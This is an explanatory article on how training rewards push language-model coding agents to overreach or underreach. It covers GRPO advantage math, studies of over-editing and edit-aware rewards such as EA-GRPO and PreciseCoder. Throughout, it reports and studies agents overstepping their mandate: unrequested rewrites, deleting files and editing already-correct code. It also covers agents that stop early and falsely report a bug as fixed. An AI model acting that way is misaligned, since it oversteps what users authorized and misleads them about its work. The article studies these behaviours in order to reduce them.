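# How training incentives push language-model agents toward overreach or underreach

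## What are overreach and underreach, and how does training shape an agent's habits?

A language-model agent is a language model, a program that generates text, connected to tools that let it act. It receives an instruction in ordinary words, calls a tool (a shell command, a file edit, a web request), reads the result, and continues until it ends the run. Coding agents, which work in a developer's files, are the kind researchers have studied most. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as working with a live programming environment over many turns, changing source code and deciding for themselves when to stop. Nobody scripts the steps, so how much the agent does depends heavily on habits it learned in training.

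Those habits can lead an agent to overreach or underreach. An agent overreaches when it does more than it was asked or permitted to do. It underreaches when it does less than it was asked to do, although it could have done what was asked.

### One bug, three outcomes

Suppose a program contains a date parser, a module that turns typed text into dates. It handles a numeric format (2028-02-29) and a written-out one (29 February 2028). A user finds that it rejects 29 February in both formats and asks an agent to fix this. The fault is in a single line, a leap-year check that both formats use.

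The agent might make a one-line fix, correcting that line, running the tests and then stopping. It might overreach with a rewrite, correcting the line but also renaming functions, replacing the hand-written parsing with a library and reorganizing the module, for a total of 80 changed lines. Or it might underreach with a partial fix, adding a four-line special case for numeric dates, the easier format, and reporting the bug as fixed while written-out dates still fail.

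The rewrite is a case of over-editing, which means changing more existing code than a correct fix needs. Overreach can also leave the code alone, as when an agent deletes a backup file it took for clutter. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an action as overeager if the prompt does not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place marked in advance as sensitive. Intentions that never become actions do not count. Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem of authorization, separate from ability, since an agent can complete its task perfectly and still overstep. What a prompt authorizes can be unclear, because users rarely list what is off-limits. Hardly anyone would object to the agent running the tests unasked, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a request to fix the parser covers adding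 a new test.

The condition "although the agent could have done it" makes underreach harder to identify. An agent that fails because it does not know the leap-year rule has not underreached. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs some evidence of ability, such as another run in which the same agent repairs the written-out format. Falsely reporting success is a separate fault. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists inaccurate self-reporting and "self-initiated overreach" as different categories. An agent that makes the partial fix and openly admits that written-out dates still fail has reported accurately but still underreached. An agent can also overreach and underreach in the same task, for example by reorganizing the whole module and leaving one format broken.

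### The stages of training

Developers train these models in several rounds, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in detail. The rounds differ in where a score is used, and therefore in how they can affect scope.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. It is scored only on how much probability it gave to the token that followed, so its conduct isn't graded. As Lambert illustrates, a model fresh from this stage may answer a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. The model still absorbs patterns from the text, including what people's bug fixes tend to look like. Yang and colleagues extend this stage with about 150 billion tokens of software material, built from millions of GitHub issues and code changes.

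Next the model imitates examples. The prediction task stays the same, but the text now consists of selected instructions and good responses to them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes training methods with a common formula, in which a coefficient sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each token. For imitation the coefficient is always 1, so training raises the probability of every token in every example with equal weight. Developers therefore have to judge quality earlier, when they choose the examples, often by keeping only those that a checker approved. If the chosen examples are mostly sprawling patches, the model will probably learn to write sprawling patches, even if nobody intended it.

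In preference training, a judge, either a person or another AI model, compares two responses and picks the better one. The recorded choices are called preference data. Developers usually use this data to fit a reward model, which assigns a single number to any new response. In the standard form, the probability that response *a* beats response *b* is σ(r_a − r_b), where r_a and r_b are the responses' numbers and σ is an increasing function that maps any value to the range from 0 to 1. Training then moves the language model toward responses with higher numbers. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs. In both cases, the training signal comes from judgments of whole responses, so it includes the judge's taste for thoroughness or brevity.

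In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a scorer rates them, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Preference training often works the same way, with a reward model as the scorer. In the newer variant, which Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the attempts, for instance by running tests.

Real training is often more complicated than this sequence. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that went through imitation, reinforcement learning, more imitation and then a second round of reinforcement learning aimed partly at human preferences. By 2026, according to Lambert, several developers were training separate specialist models and then using all of them to teach a single student model. A finished agent's habit of rewriting modules could therefore come from any stage.

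### From a score to a habit

An episode is one complete training attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final score. For a chat model that means one prompt and one reply, while an agent's episode can include dozens of tool calls. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final result of the episode. For example, when Yang and colleagues train the code-editing step, they give a reward of 1 if the patch passes all the unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code on known inputs and check the answers) and 0 otherwise, with no credit for style or method.

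*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) expresses such a reward as r = T(Ĉ), where Ĉ is the program after the agent's edits and T returns 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 otherwise. The formula does not include ℓ, the number of edited lines.

To turn rewards into updates, many researchers use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, each attempt *i* receives a reward r_i, and the method computes an advantage:

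$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from that group's rewards alone. The update makes every token the model produced in an attempt more likely in that context if the attempt scored above its group's average, and less likely if it scored below. The effect is stronger the more standard deviations the score is from the average.

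Four attempts at the date parser could produce the three outcomes above plus a wrong guess that changes one irrelevant line. Here are the rewards and resulting advantages under three possible scoring rules.

| Attempt | Lines changed | Tests cover both formats | Tests cover numeric dates only | Both formats, minus 0.005 per changed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line fix | 1 | 1 → +1.00 | 1 → +0.58 | 0.995 → +1.41 |
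| Rewrite | 80 | 1 → +1.00 | 1 → +0.58 | 0.60 → +0.48 |
| Partial fix | 4 | 0 → −1.00 | 1 → +0.58 | −0.02 → −0.96 |
| Wrong guess | 1 | 0 → −1.00 | 0 → −1.73 | −0.005 → −0.93 |

The first rule encourages the one-line fix and the rewrite equally. The second encourages the partial fix just as much as those two, which is the simplest way for training to reward stopping early. The third favors the one-line fix, but the rewrite still comes out positive because the two failures lower the average.

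The advantage also applies to the attempt as a whole. In the rewrite, training reinforces the needless renaming of functions as much as the corrected leap-year line, because an outcome reward does not distinguish the changes that earned the score from those that didn't. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each step, but it requires a way to judge steps.

If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, the formula makes every advantage zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as *RePO* (2025) points out. Tasks that are far too easy or far too hard therefore have no effect on training. Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in advantage. Suppose all four attempts pass, two with one-line fixes and two with rewrites. Under the third rule, the fixes get an advantage of +1 and the rewrites get −1, and these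 values would be the same if the deduction per line were ten times smaller.

A model can develop these habits without wanting reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward mostly strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. For example, rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens its routines for recognizing and seeking out trash. A second essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, observes that quite different motives can all fit behavior that scores well. The score alone doesn't show whether an agent rewrites modules out of habit or because of something closer to a belief about what graders like (reward seeking).

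### Indifference and pressure

A reward is neutral about scope if, among attempts at the same task, those that do more score the same on average as those that do less. It exerts pressure on scope if wider attempts tend to outscore narrower ones, or the reverse. A neutral reward doesn't systematically push the agent toward doing more or less, so its habits from earlier training stages should roughly persist. Many training recipes also penalize drifting away from the starting model, which helps preserve those habits.

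Training depends on how rewards differ between attempts. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that the basic update in this family of methods is the covariance between the reward and the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make an attempt more likely. Adding a constant to every reward therefore doesn't change the update, so a bonus for good behavior has no effect if every attempt receives the same bonus.

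A reward can therefore influence scope without measuring it. The first rule in the table scores the one-line fix and the rewrite equally, yet the two passing attempts changed 40.5 lines on average and the two failing ones changed 2.5. If larger edits also went with success across thousands of tasks, a reward for passing tests would favor over-editing even though edit size was not part of the score.

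Covariance is only a first guide to what training will do, however. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, compare it with the actual initial change in a behavior *z*, such as the length of a response, under an idealized version of the update. They split the possible movements of the model's parameters into directions *k*. Writing z_k and r_k for how the behavior and the reward each vary along a direction, they find

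$$\text{covariance} = \sum_k z_k r_k + \text{a remainder}, \qquad \text{initial change in } z = \sum_k \mu_k z_k r_k$$

The extra factor μ_k measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to a small step in direction *k*. A few directions can have a very large μ_k and outweigh the rest, so the two sums can have opposite signs. In the case of scope, training could make edits wider even though narrow attempts score slightly better on average, because one very sensitive direction happens to combine wide edits with success. Lin and colleagues studied the length of answers to mathematics and logic problems, so this effect is only a possibility for scope, but the covariance alone can't rule it out.

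Training may also change an agent's habits when the reward is neutral about them. Random rewards favor no particular behavior, yet *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on them can change how well some models perform. Researchers dispute the reason. One proposal is that a step in GRPO that limits the size of updates favors behavior the model was already likely to produce. Mao and colleagues put more weight on the starting model and the cues in the prompt. So some drift in an agent's scope under a seemingly neutral reward would not prove that the reward favored it.

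### How much different kinds of evidence can show

The best evidence that a reward causes overreach or underreach comes from training runs that use the same starting model, tasks and method and differ only in the reward. Zhan and colleagues come close to this design. They train the same base models once on test results alone and once with an added term for precise edits. The full PreciseCoder method also normalizes the two terms separately, so slightly more than the reward changes, though they test alternative reward terms as well. Academic groups can run such controlled comparisons mostly on small open models and narrow tasks, and a mechanism that appears there may be weaker in a large commercial agent, or outweighed by other training.

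Comparisons among finished models rank second. They are good at showing that a habit exists and how common it is in agents people use, which small training runs cannot do, but they are poor at showing what causes it. Two products can differ in pretraining data, size, examples and rewards, and Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. The software around the model differs too. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) attributes part of the variation in coding agents' boundary violations to the design of the agent and its tools, so a difference between two products may not come from their models. Researchers can draw much stronger causal inferences when they hold the model fixed and change only the prompt, as Qu and colleagues do with paired versions of each task, but those inferences are about how people use the agent rather than how it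 was trained.

Logs of real sessions belong in this second group, and they can also miss problems. Tang and colleagues count a problem only when the developer objects in the conversation. Unrequested rewrites tend to provoke objections, but a small fault may go uncounted because the developer fixes it without comment. Even when a failure is plain, its cause often can't be determined from the log, and their coding scheme has a category for such cases.

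Developers' own explanations come last, and are most useful as hypotheses for a controlled experiment. A company that says a particular reward made its model too eager may well be right, since it has seen training data and internal tests that outsiders have not. But companies choose which explanations to publish, and they usually don't include a comparison run that others could check.

Most of the controlled experiments involve coding agents, because tests make their work easy to score and the number of changed lines roughly measures its scope. Both score and scope are harder to measure for an agent that books travel or answers email. The same incentives apply to any agent trained this way, but how strongly they affect scope outside of coding is much less well tested.

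## Why can a reward for passing tests teach a coding agent to change too much?

A reward for passing tests is the same for the one-line fix of the date parser as for the 80-line rewrite. This explains why training might not reduce an agent's over-editing, but not why training would increase it. Over-editing might increase because broad edits pass more often than narrow ones during training, so the agent learns to make broad edits. Or the training tasks might all need a change, so the agent is never rewarded for leaving code as it is.

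### What a test suite checks

Yang and colleagues train Kimi-Dev with a pass-or-fail reward that depends on how the finished program behaves on the test inputs. A needless edit lowers the reward only if it breaks something a test covers. Late in training, they also put successful attempts from recent rounds back into the training batch, which reinforces a passing patch a second time, along with any unnecessary edits in it.

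Code can pass its tests even when much of it is unnecessary. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives the example of a function with an off-by-one error that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, type conversion and handling of missing values. Both fixes pass the same five tests, so both would earn a reward of 1.

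Some developers have used a reward that does respond to the size of a patch. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, compare the model's patch with the one that the project's developers actually merged. A badly formatted answer gets −1. Any other answer gets a similarity score between 0 and 1 from a standard Python text-comparison tool, which computes

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

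where M is the amount of matching text and T is the combined length of the two patches. Suppose the merged patch has 4 lines, and the model's patch contains those 4 lines plus 36 others. Counting in lines for simplicity, the score is 2 × 4 / 44, or about 0.18, while an exact copy would get 1. Extra changes are expensive under this rule.

But similarity is a poor measure of correctness. A patch that copies the merged one except for a single wrong operator scores close to 1 and may fail every test, while a correct repair written differently can score very low. If the developers also tidied up unrelated code in their patch, the model would need to make the same changes to get full marks. Wei and colleagues chose similarity mainly because running real projects takes a lot of resources and many lack a working test environment. Yang and colleagues argue that running the tests reduces shortcuts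 and gives better solutions. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which also trains on patch similarity, reports that text similarity is unreliable below 0.5, and that having a language model judge whether two patches mean the same thing works better.

Tests are a good way to check whether a repair works, but they mostly don't measure how much code it changes. Text similarity has roughly the opposite strengths. Edit-aware rewards are designed to combine the two.

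### How breadth can come along with success

Suppose an agent makes six attempts at one task under GRPO, three narrow and three broad. One narrow attempt and two broad attempts pass. Half pass overall, so the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failing attempt gets −1.

| Attempts | Passing | Failing | Total advantage |
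|---|---|---|---|
| Three narrow | 1 (+1) | 2 (−1 each) | −1 |
| Three broad | 2 (+1 each) | 1 (−1) | +1 |

On balance the update favors broad attempts, although the reward has no term for scope. More generally, if a group has n broad attempts, a fraction p_b of them pass, and a fraction p of the whole group passes, the advantages of the broad attempts add up to

$$\frac{n\,(p_b - p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

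The reward favors broad edits whenever broad attempts pass more often than the group as a whole. If two narrow attempts and one broad attempt had passed instead, it would have favored narrow edits.

If all six attempts at a task pass, they earn equal rewards, so training doesn't favor a smaller edit over a larger one. In one training run with groups of six, Zhan and colleagues found that all six attempts passed in 51% of groups and all six failed in 14%. A reward based only on tests would have given no basis for preferring one attempt over another in those 65% of groups. As an agent gets better at its training tasks, more of its edits face no pressure to stay small.

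When nearly every attempt in a group passes, one failure can have a large effect. If all three broad attempts pass and one of the three narrow ones fails, the failure gets an advantage of −2.24. The three narrow attempts' advantages then sum to −1.34, a stronger push toward breadth than in the table. If one broad attempt failed instead, the push toward narrow edits would be equally strong. Over many tasks these chance failures should roughly cancel out, but they could make the size of edits fluctuate during training.

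One plausible reason broad attempts might pass more often is that a rewrite doesn't require finding the bug. An agent that can write a date parser from scratch can replace a broken one without working out which line was wrong. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes models trained only on correctness as making large modifications to "hit" a correct solution.

But rewriting can also add bugs, as one of their examples shows. A function should round numbers to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, but its two rounding directions are swapped. Changing two lines fixes it. A model trained only on correctness instead rewrote the whole function, and its version turns −14.5 into −14 rather than −15. Whether rewriting more code helps depends on how often it avoids the existing bug and how often it adds a new one.

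### Training runs that rewarded only correctness

Ke and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B), to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. To make the training tasks, they prompted a model to insert bugs into correct programs, producing 10,242 broken Python programs and 11,200 broken Verilog programs. The models being trained received a problem description and a broken program, and wrote out the whole repaired program in one reply. The researchers used GRPO to train them, with a reward based only on correctness.

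Ke and colleagues measured the size of each repair by its edit cost, which is the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced divided by the number of lines in the broken program. During training, the edit cost rose past 0.6, or more than six changed lines for every ten in the original. Comments and layout don't explain the increase, because the researchers removed both before counting.

They then tested the models on separate programs. The third column below gives the share of all attempts that passed every test with an edit cost no higher than the reference repair's. The last column gives the proportion of passing repairs that were minimal, which is the third column divided by the pass rate.

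| Test | Pass rate | Correct minimal fixes | Minimal share of passing repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, 3B | 53.8% → 80.5% | 33.7% → 34.3% | 63% → 43% |
| Python, 7B | 86.3% → 89.8% | 60.7% → 47.4% | 70% → 53% |
| Verilog, 3B | 45.9% → 47.9% | 34.1% → 18.6% | 74% → 39% |
| Verilog, 7B | 57.4% → 68.4% | 36.7% → 8.5% | 64% → 12% |

After training, the share of passing repairs that were minimal fell in all four cases. The drop was most striking for the 7B model on Verilog, which solved more problems than before, but only about one in eight of its passing repairs was minimal, down from nearly two in three. The 3B model on Python produced correct minimal fixes no less often than before, but it also learned to solve many more problems, and most of the additional repairs were larger than necessary.

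The habit of rewriting also carried over to Verilog, a language that wasn't part of this training. After the model was trained on Python for correctness alone, its rate of correct minimal fixes on Verilog fell from 36.4% to 10.9%, and its pass rate fell from 57.1% to 48.8%. This looks more like a general habit than one specific to the training problems.

The best evidence that the reward mattered comes from a parallel run. Ke and colleagues added a penalty for larger edits and kept the data, the number of training steps and the other settings the same. On Verilog, the 7B model from that run passed 68.7% of the time, and nearly all of its passing repairs were minimal. So neither reinforcement learning itself nor the training problems made such large rewrites unavoidable.

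Zhan and colleagues found a similar trend when they trained a newer model, the 4B version of Qwen3.5, on programs with single-line bugs. The average edit on the training tasks grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines, even though the prompt asked for a minimal edit. For the first 150 steps, edit size and pass rate rose and fell together. Then the pass rate began to level off, but the edits kept growing.

The correctness-only run by Zhu and colleagues is less informative about growth. They trained a 4B Qwen3 model on programs with one to ten inserted bugs, then tested it on kinds of bugs not included in that training. Their measure, excess distance, compares the model's repair with the known minimal repair by how far each is from the broken program. It counts changed tokens, adjusted for code length, and zero means the model changed as much as the minimal repair did. After correctness-only training, the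 excess distance was 0.189, with a pass rate of 73.5%. Adding a term for edit size reduced the excess distance to 0.050.

The run shows that a reward for correctness alone leaves much larger edits than a reward that also covers their size, but it doesn't show that the edits grew during training. An appendix gives an untrained model's excess distance as 0.089, about half the score after correctness-only training, but the two scores come from different tests. Every program in the untrained model's test had exactly one bug, and scores there tended to be lower. A model trained with the edit-size term, for instance, got 0.024 on that test and 0.050 on the other.

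In all three studies, the model repaired a single function or short program rather than working through a project with tools. Ke and colleagues' models also had to write out the whole program regardless of how much they changed, so a rewrite took little extra text. An agent that edits files through a tool has to produce more text to change more lines, so it may be less prone to changing too much.

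### Do broad edits really win?

Zhan and colleagues got results that complicate this explanation when they tested each model on 1,205 held-out programs with single-line bugs, before and after training that rewarded only correctness. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* introduced edit precision, the share of edited lines that the repair needed.

| Model | Pass rate | Edit precision | Edited lines per task |
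|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 36.5% → 55.1% | 35.8% → 30.0% | 15.3 → 13.8 |
| 9B | 41.2% → 63.9% | 43.9% → 41.7% | 13.7 → 11.9 |
| 27B | 72.9% → 76.3% | 49.8% → 43.2% | 7.4 → 7.9 |

On the held-out programs, precision fell at every model size, but the average edit became smaller at 4B and 9B and only slightly larger at 27B. This is hard to reconcile with the growth in edit size during training. Training edits grew from about 4 to 8 lines, while even the untrained 4B model averaged 15.3 lines on the held-out programs. The doubling on the training tasks therefore shouldn't be taken to describe the finished model in general.

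Failed attempts probably explain part of how an agent can edit fewer lines and still be less precise. An edit that repairs nothing counts as zero precision, so a model that fixes more bugs should score higher unless its successful edits get worse. Dividing precision by recall, the share of bugs that the model repaired, roughly estimates the precision of successful edits alone. This estimate fell from 74% to 50% at 4B, from 83% to 61% at 9B and from 67% to 61% at 27B. The average number of lines edited also includes failed attempts that changed many lines. If training removed many of those attempts, the average could fall even as successful repairs included more unnecessary changes. That would also fit Ke and colleagues' finding that a smaller share of passing repairs was minimal.

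Comparing attempts at the same task tests more directly whether broader edits pass more often. Zhan and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per task from the untrained 4B and 9B models and found a weak relationship in the other direction. Making a smaller edit correlated with passing at 0.13 for the 4B model and 0.14 for the 9B model, so at the start of training, passing attempts tended to be slightly narrower than failing ones. If the six-attempt example had been typical of these groups, its narrow attempts would have had the positive total.

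So the simple explanation, that training favors broad edits because they pass more often, doesn't fit these models at the start of training. It might still become true later, because the correlation was measured before training and could change as the models learn which kinds of repair work. A few enormous failed rewrites could also produce a correlation in favor of small edits, even if ten-line repairs pass more often than one-line repairs. And a few sensitive directions could outweigh the overall covariance, as Lin and colleagues describe. There is no direct evidence for any of these possibilities in over-editing.

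Edits kept growing after the pass rate leveled off, but this may not mean that broader edits earned higher rewards. Once most attempts pass, tests do little to limit the size of edits, so it can drift. Zhan and colleagues interpret the same curve as the reward periodically encouraging over-editing. But GRPO compares attempts at the same task, and an average that rises over time doesn't show whether the broader attempts did better in those comparisons.

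Zhan and colleagues' experiments support the claim that rewarding only correctness tends to make successful repairs less precise, and that changing the reward can prevent this, but why it happens is less clear. They go further than their data when they call test-only rewards the root cause of over-editing, because the 4B model already changed 15.3 lines on average to fix single-line bugs before they trained it. Earlier training with tests may have contributed to that, but so may the examples it imitated or the code it learned from.

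### When every training task needs a change

The other mechanism operates even if broad edits do no better than narrow ones. If every training program contains a bug, returning the program unchanged always fails. Under GRPO with groups of six attempts, an attempt that changes nothing gets an advantage of −1 if three of the six pass and −2.24 if five pass. The best it can get is zero, when the whole group fails. Leaving the code alone is never the right answer during training, so nothing in the reward offsets this pressure to edit.

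Wei and colleagues ran into a version of this problem while preparing the data for SWE-RL. At first they showed the model only the files that the developers had changed in each task. Because every file in the training examples had been changed, the model learned to edit every file it was given and couldn't handle irrelevant ones. To counter this, they added relevant files that the developers hadn't changed.

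Zhan and colleagues tested for a similar habit by asking their models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. Even before correctness-only training, each model changed more than 60% of the programs. After training, the share left unchanged (the no-op rate) fell from 30.6% to 19.3% for the 4B model, from 36.6% to 30.7% for the 9B model, and from 31.1% to 26.9% for the 27B model.

Most of the additional edits seem to have been harmless, at least as measured by the tests. The share of correct programs that failed their tests afterward fell from 19.3% to 17.8% for the 4B model, from 18.7% to 11.4% for the 9B model and from 15.5% to 12.6% for the 27B model. The trained models changed working code more often but broke it less often, as one would expect from a reward for working programs with no penalty for needless changes. This drop in breakage may not hold in larger projects, since the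 27B model broke 13.1% of already repaired repositories after this training, compared with 11.0% before.

The models' written reasoning hints at how the habit works. The 9B model could reason for up to 16,384 tokens. The correctness-only version left correct programs unchanged 34% of the time when it used the whole allowance, but only 1% of the time when it stopped earlier. Zhan and colleagues describe a chain of reasoning that stops early as having "found" a bug. Looking until something seems wrong and then changing it is a good strategy on the training tasks, because every program there has something wrong with it.

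Correctness-only training did more than teach the models to assume that a user who asks for a fix is right that the code has a bug. Zhan and colleagues tried a different prompt that told the models to check for a bug and return the code unchanged if they found none. It helped every model a lot, but the correctness-only models still lagged. At 9B, the untrained model left 71.0% of correct programs alone, compared with 51.5% for the correctness-only model, a much wider gap than under the original prompt.

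They also added the missing kind of task by including 1,055 correct programs in the training set alongside the 5,274 broken ones, without telling the model which were which. The no-op rate jumped to 73.7% for the 4B model and 71.8% for the 9B model. Repairs of broken programs also became more precise, although the reward for those programs still depended only on tests. The pass rate was somewhat lower, at 50.6% instead of 55.1% for the 4B model and 61.3% instead of 63.9% for the 9B model.

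This is strong evidence that training on correct programs can teach restraint, but it doesn't test the missing-task explanation in isolation, because the experiment changed part of the reward as well as the mix of tasks. On correct programs, the reward also went up when the model changed fewer lines. Without that term, a harmless rewrite would have scored as well as leaving the program alone. The task mix also can't be the whole explanation, because Zhan and colleagues' edit-aware reward raised no-op rates to between 46% and 52% without any correct programs in training.

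Finished coding agents show a similar weakness. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called FixedBench from 200 real software issues that the developers' fixes had already resolved. The agent received the original bug report, as it might if nobody had closed an old ticket. It was supposed to leave the working code alone, but could change tests and documentation without penalty. Across five models, agents made needless code changes in 35% to 65% of cases, even though they had a working test environment and the fix was the latest entry in the project history.

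The wording of the request made a large difference. These are the shares of already-fixed issues where two of the agents correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

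Asking an agent to reproduce the bug didn't help by itself, and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The improvement came from stating that making no change was acceptable. More reasoning didn't bring a similar improvement. GPT-5.4 mini's rate was 61.5% at its lowest effort setting and 65.8% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error. In some runs the agent worked out that the issue was already fixed and edited the code anyway. This suggests that the problem is often that the agent doesn't treat doing nothing as success, rather than that it fails to notice the fix.

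Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that training on tasks that always need a change might cause this. Their explanation is plausible given how such tasks are usually built. SWE-bench, from which they drew their issues, keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the developers' fix and passes after it, so an empty patch can never succeed. However, they tested finished agents rather than training any, so the cause remains a hypothesis. Zhan and colleagues' experiments make the explanation more credible, but only for much smaller models and shorter programs.

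A general tendency to edit doesn't easily explain another FixedBench result. In 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the correct fix with a faulty one from a weaker model, so the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. Both models did so more often than when the issue really had been fixed, though the two sets of tasks differ. With the instruction that allowed making no change, the rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. These agents may partly be reacting to signs that someone has already dealt with the issue, without checking carefully enough whether the fix works.

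## Can a reward for smaller edits correct this?

Developers can include edit size in the reward, so that smaller edits score higher. Several research groups have tried this, and all of them got much smaller repairs. How many working repairs are lost varies, and it depends a lot on how the reward ranks a repair that works but changes more than it needs to against one that fails.

### How the rewards work

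Zhu and colleagues subtract excess distance directly. If e is how much more of the broken program the repair changes than the known minimal repair does, as a share of the code's tokens, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.1 - e & \text{if the repair passes the tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

A passing repair as small as the minimal one scores 0.1. With an excess of 0.2 it scores −0.1, which is still better than failing, but with an excess of 0.4 it scores −0.3, which is worse. The break-even point is an excess of 0.3. When Zhu and colleagues asked already-trained models to fix bugs, GPT-5.4's passing repairs had an average excess of 0.33 without extended reasoning, and a repair with that excess would score below a failure. If a model in training could fix a bug only by rewriting most of the function, this reward would favor returning the function unchanged. That rarely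 matters in their dataset, because every bug there has a small fix.

Ke and colleagues rule this out. Their method, edit-aware GRPO or EA-GRPO, gives every failure 0 and penalizes edit size only among passing attempts, and only when the share of the group that passes reaches a threshold α. If D_i is the edit cost of passing attempt *i*, its penalty and reward are

$$P_i = \sigma\left(\frac{D_i - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right), \qquad R_i = 1 - \beta P_i$$

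with the mean and standard deviation taken over the passing attempts. Below the threshold, every pass simply gets 1. Since σ keeps the penalty between 0 and 1, their best settings (α = 0.8, β = 0.05) put every pass between 0.95 and 1.

A deduction of at most 5% for edit size has a strong effect when every attempt in a group passes but almost none when one fails, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight attempts in a group pass, four with small edits and four with large edits of equal size. Their rewards of 0.987 and 0.963 become advantages of +1 and −1. If one of the large edits had failed, the small edits would get +0.41, the other large ones +0.34, and the failure −2.64.

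Zhan and colleagues designed PreciseCoder to reward only the edited lines that did some work. The scoring program matches each block of the model's edits to a fault in a reference repair. It then takes the reference repair, swaps in the model's block for that one fault, and runs the tests. If they pass, the model gets credit for the fault, and the program looks for the smallest part of the block that still repairs it. Recall is again the share of faults repaired, while precision counts only the lines in those smallest parts as needed, with a cap on the credit for a fix much longer than the reference. The reward combines them with the test result T, which is 1 or 0:

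$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad r = \tfrac{2}{3}\,T + \tfrac{1}{3}\,F_1$$

A program that passes gets full recall automatically. For the date parser, the one-line fix scores 1. Only one of the 80 lines in the rewrite was needed, so its precision is 0.0125, its F1 is about 0.025 and its reward is about 0.67. The partial fix gets 0. In a program with two faults, repairing one of them would earn some reward, so the model can learn from a group in which every attempt fails.

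Zhan and colleagues standardize the test score T and F1 separately within each group, then add them with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. This keeps every pass above every failure. The standardized test scores of a pass and a failure in the same group differ by at least 2, which becomes at least 1.33 after weighting. Two standardized F1 scores in a group of six differ by at most √12, or about 3.46, so F1 can offset at most 1.15 of that gap.

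The model learns nothing from a group of attempts when the reward gives no basis for preferring one over another. When the same training attempts were rescored with each reward, the share of such groups fell from 65% with test results alone to 48% with EA-GRPO and 39% with PreciseCoder. In most of the groups that made up that 39%, all six attempts had made the identical correct fix.

### What the trained models do

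Zhan and colleagues trained the same three models with each reward and tested them on held-out programs with single-line bugs. For the last column, they asked the models to fix programs that were already correct.

| Model and reward | Pass rate | Edited lines | Edit precision | No-op rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, tests only | 55.1% | 13.8 | 30.0% | 19.3% |
| 4B, EA-GRPO | 53.3% | 3.7 | 58.6% | 43.3% |
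| 4B, PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 3.0 | 64.9% | 48.0% |
| 9B, tests only | 63.9% | 11.9 | 41.7% | 30.7% |
| 9B, EA-GRPO | 59.3% | 3.5 | 67.0% | 47.0% |
| 9B, PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 3.0 | 67.7% | 51.6% |
| 27B, tests only | 76.3% | 7.9 | 43.2% | 26.9% |
| 27B, EA-GRPO | 77.3% | 2.7 | 77.0% | 44.4% |
| 27B, PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 2.6 | 79.2% | 45.8% |

Both edit-aware rewards cut the average edit by roughly two-thirds or more at every model size. They also made the models leave correct code unchanged more often, although even the best of them changed about half of the correct programs.

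Making fewer edits didn't always lead to fewer broken programs. When the 27B EA-GRPO model was given correct programs, 16.6% of them failed their tests afterward, compared with 12.6% for the model trained on tests alone. EA-GRPO also broke slightly more programs than tests-only training at 4B and 9B. PreciseCoder broke fewer than tests-only training at 4B and 27B and about as many at 9B.

In Ke and colleagues' own comparison, the largest gain was for the 7B model on Verilog, where correct minimal fixes rose from 8.5% of attempts under correctness-only training to 68.1% under EA-GRPO, with almost the same pass rate. On Python, they rose from 47.4% to 81.6% at 7B and from 34.3% to 68.0% at 3B. The smallest gain was for the 3B model on Verilog, from 18.6% to 37.4%.

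### Do smaller edits cost correct repairs?

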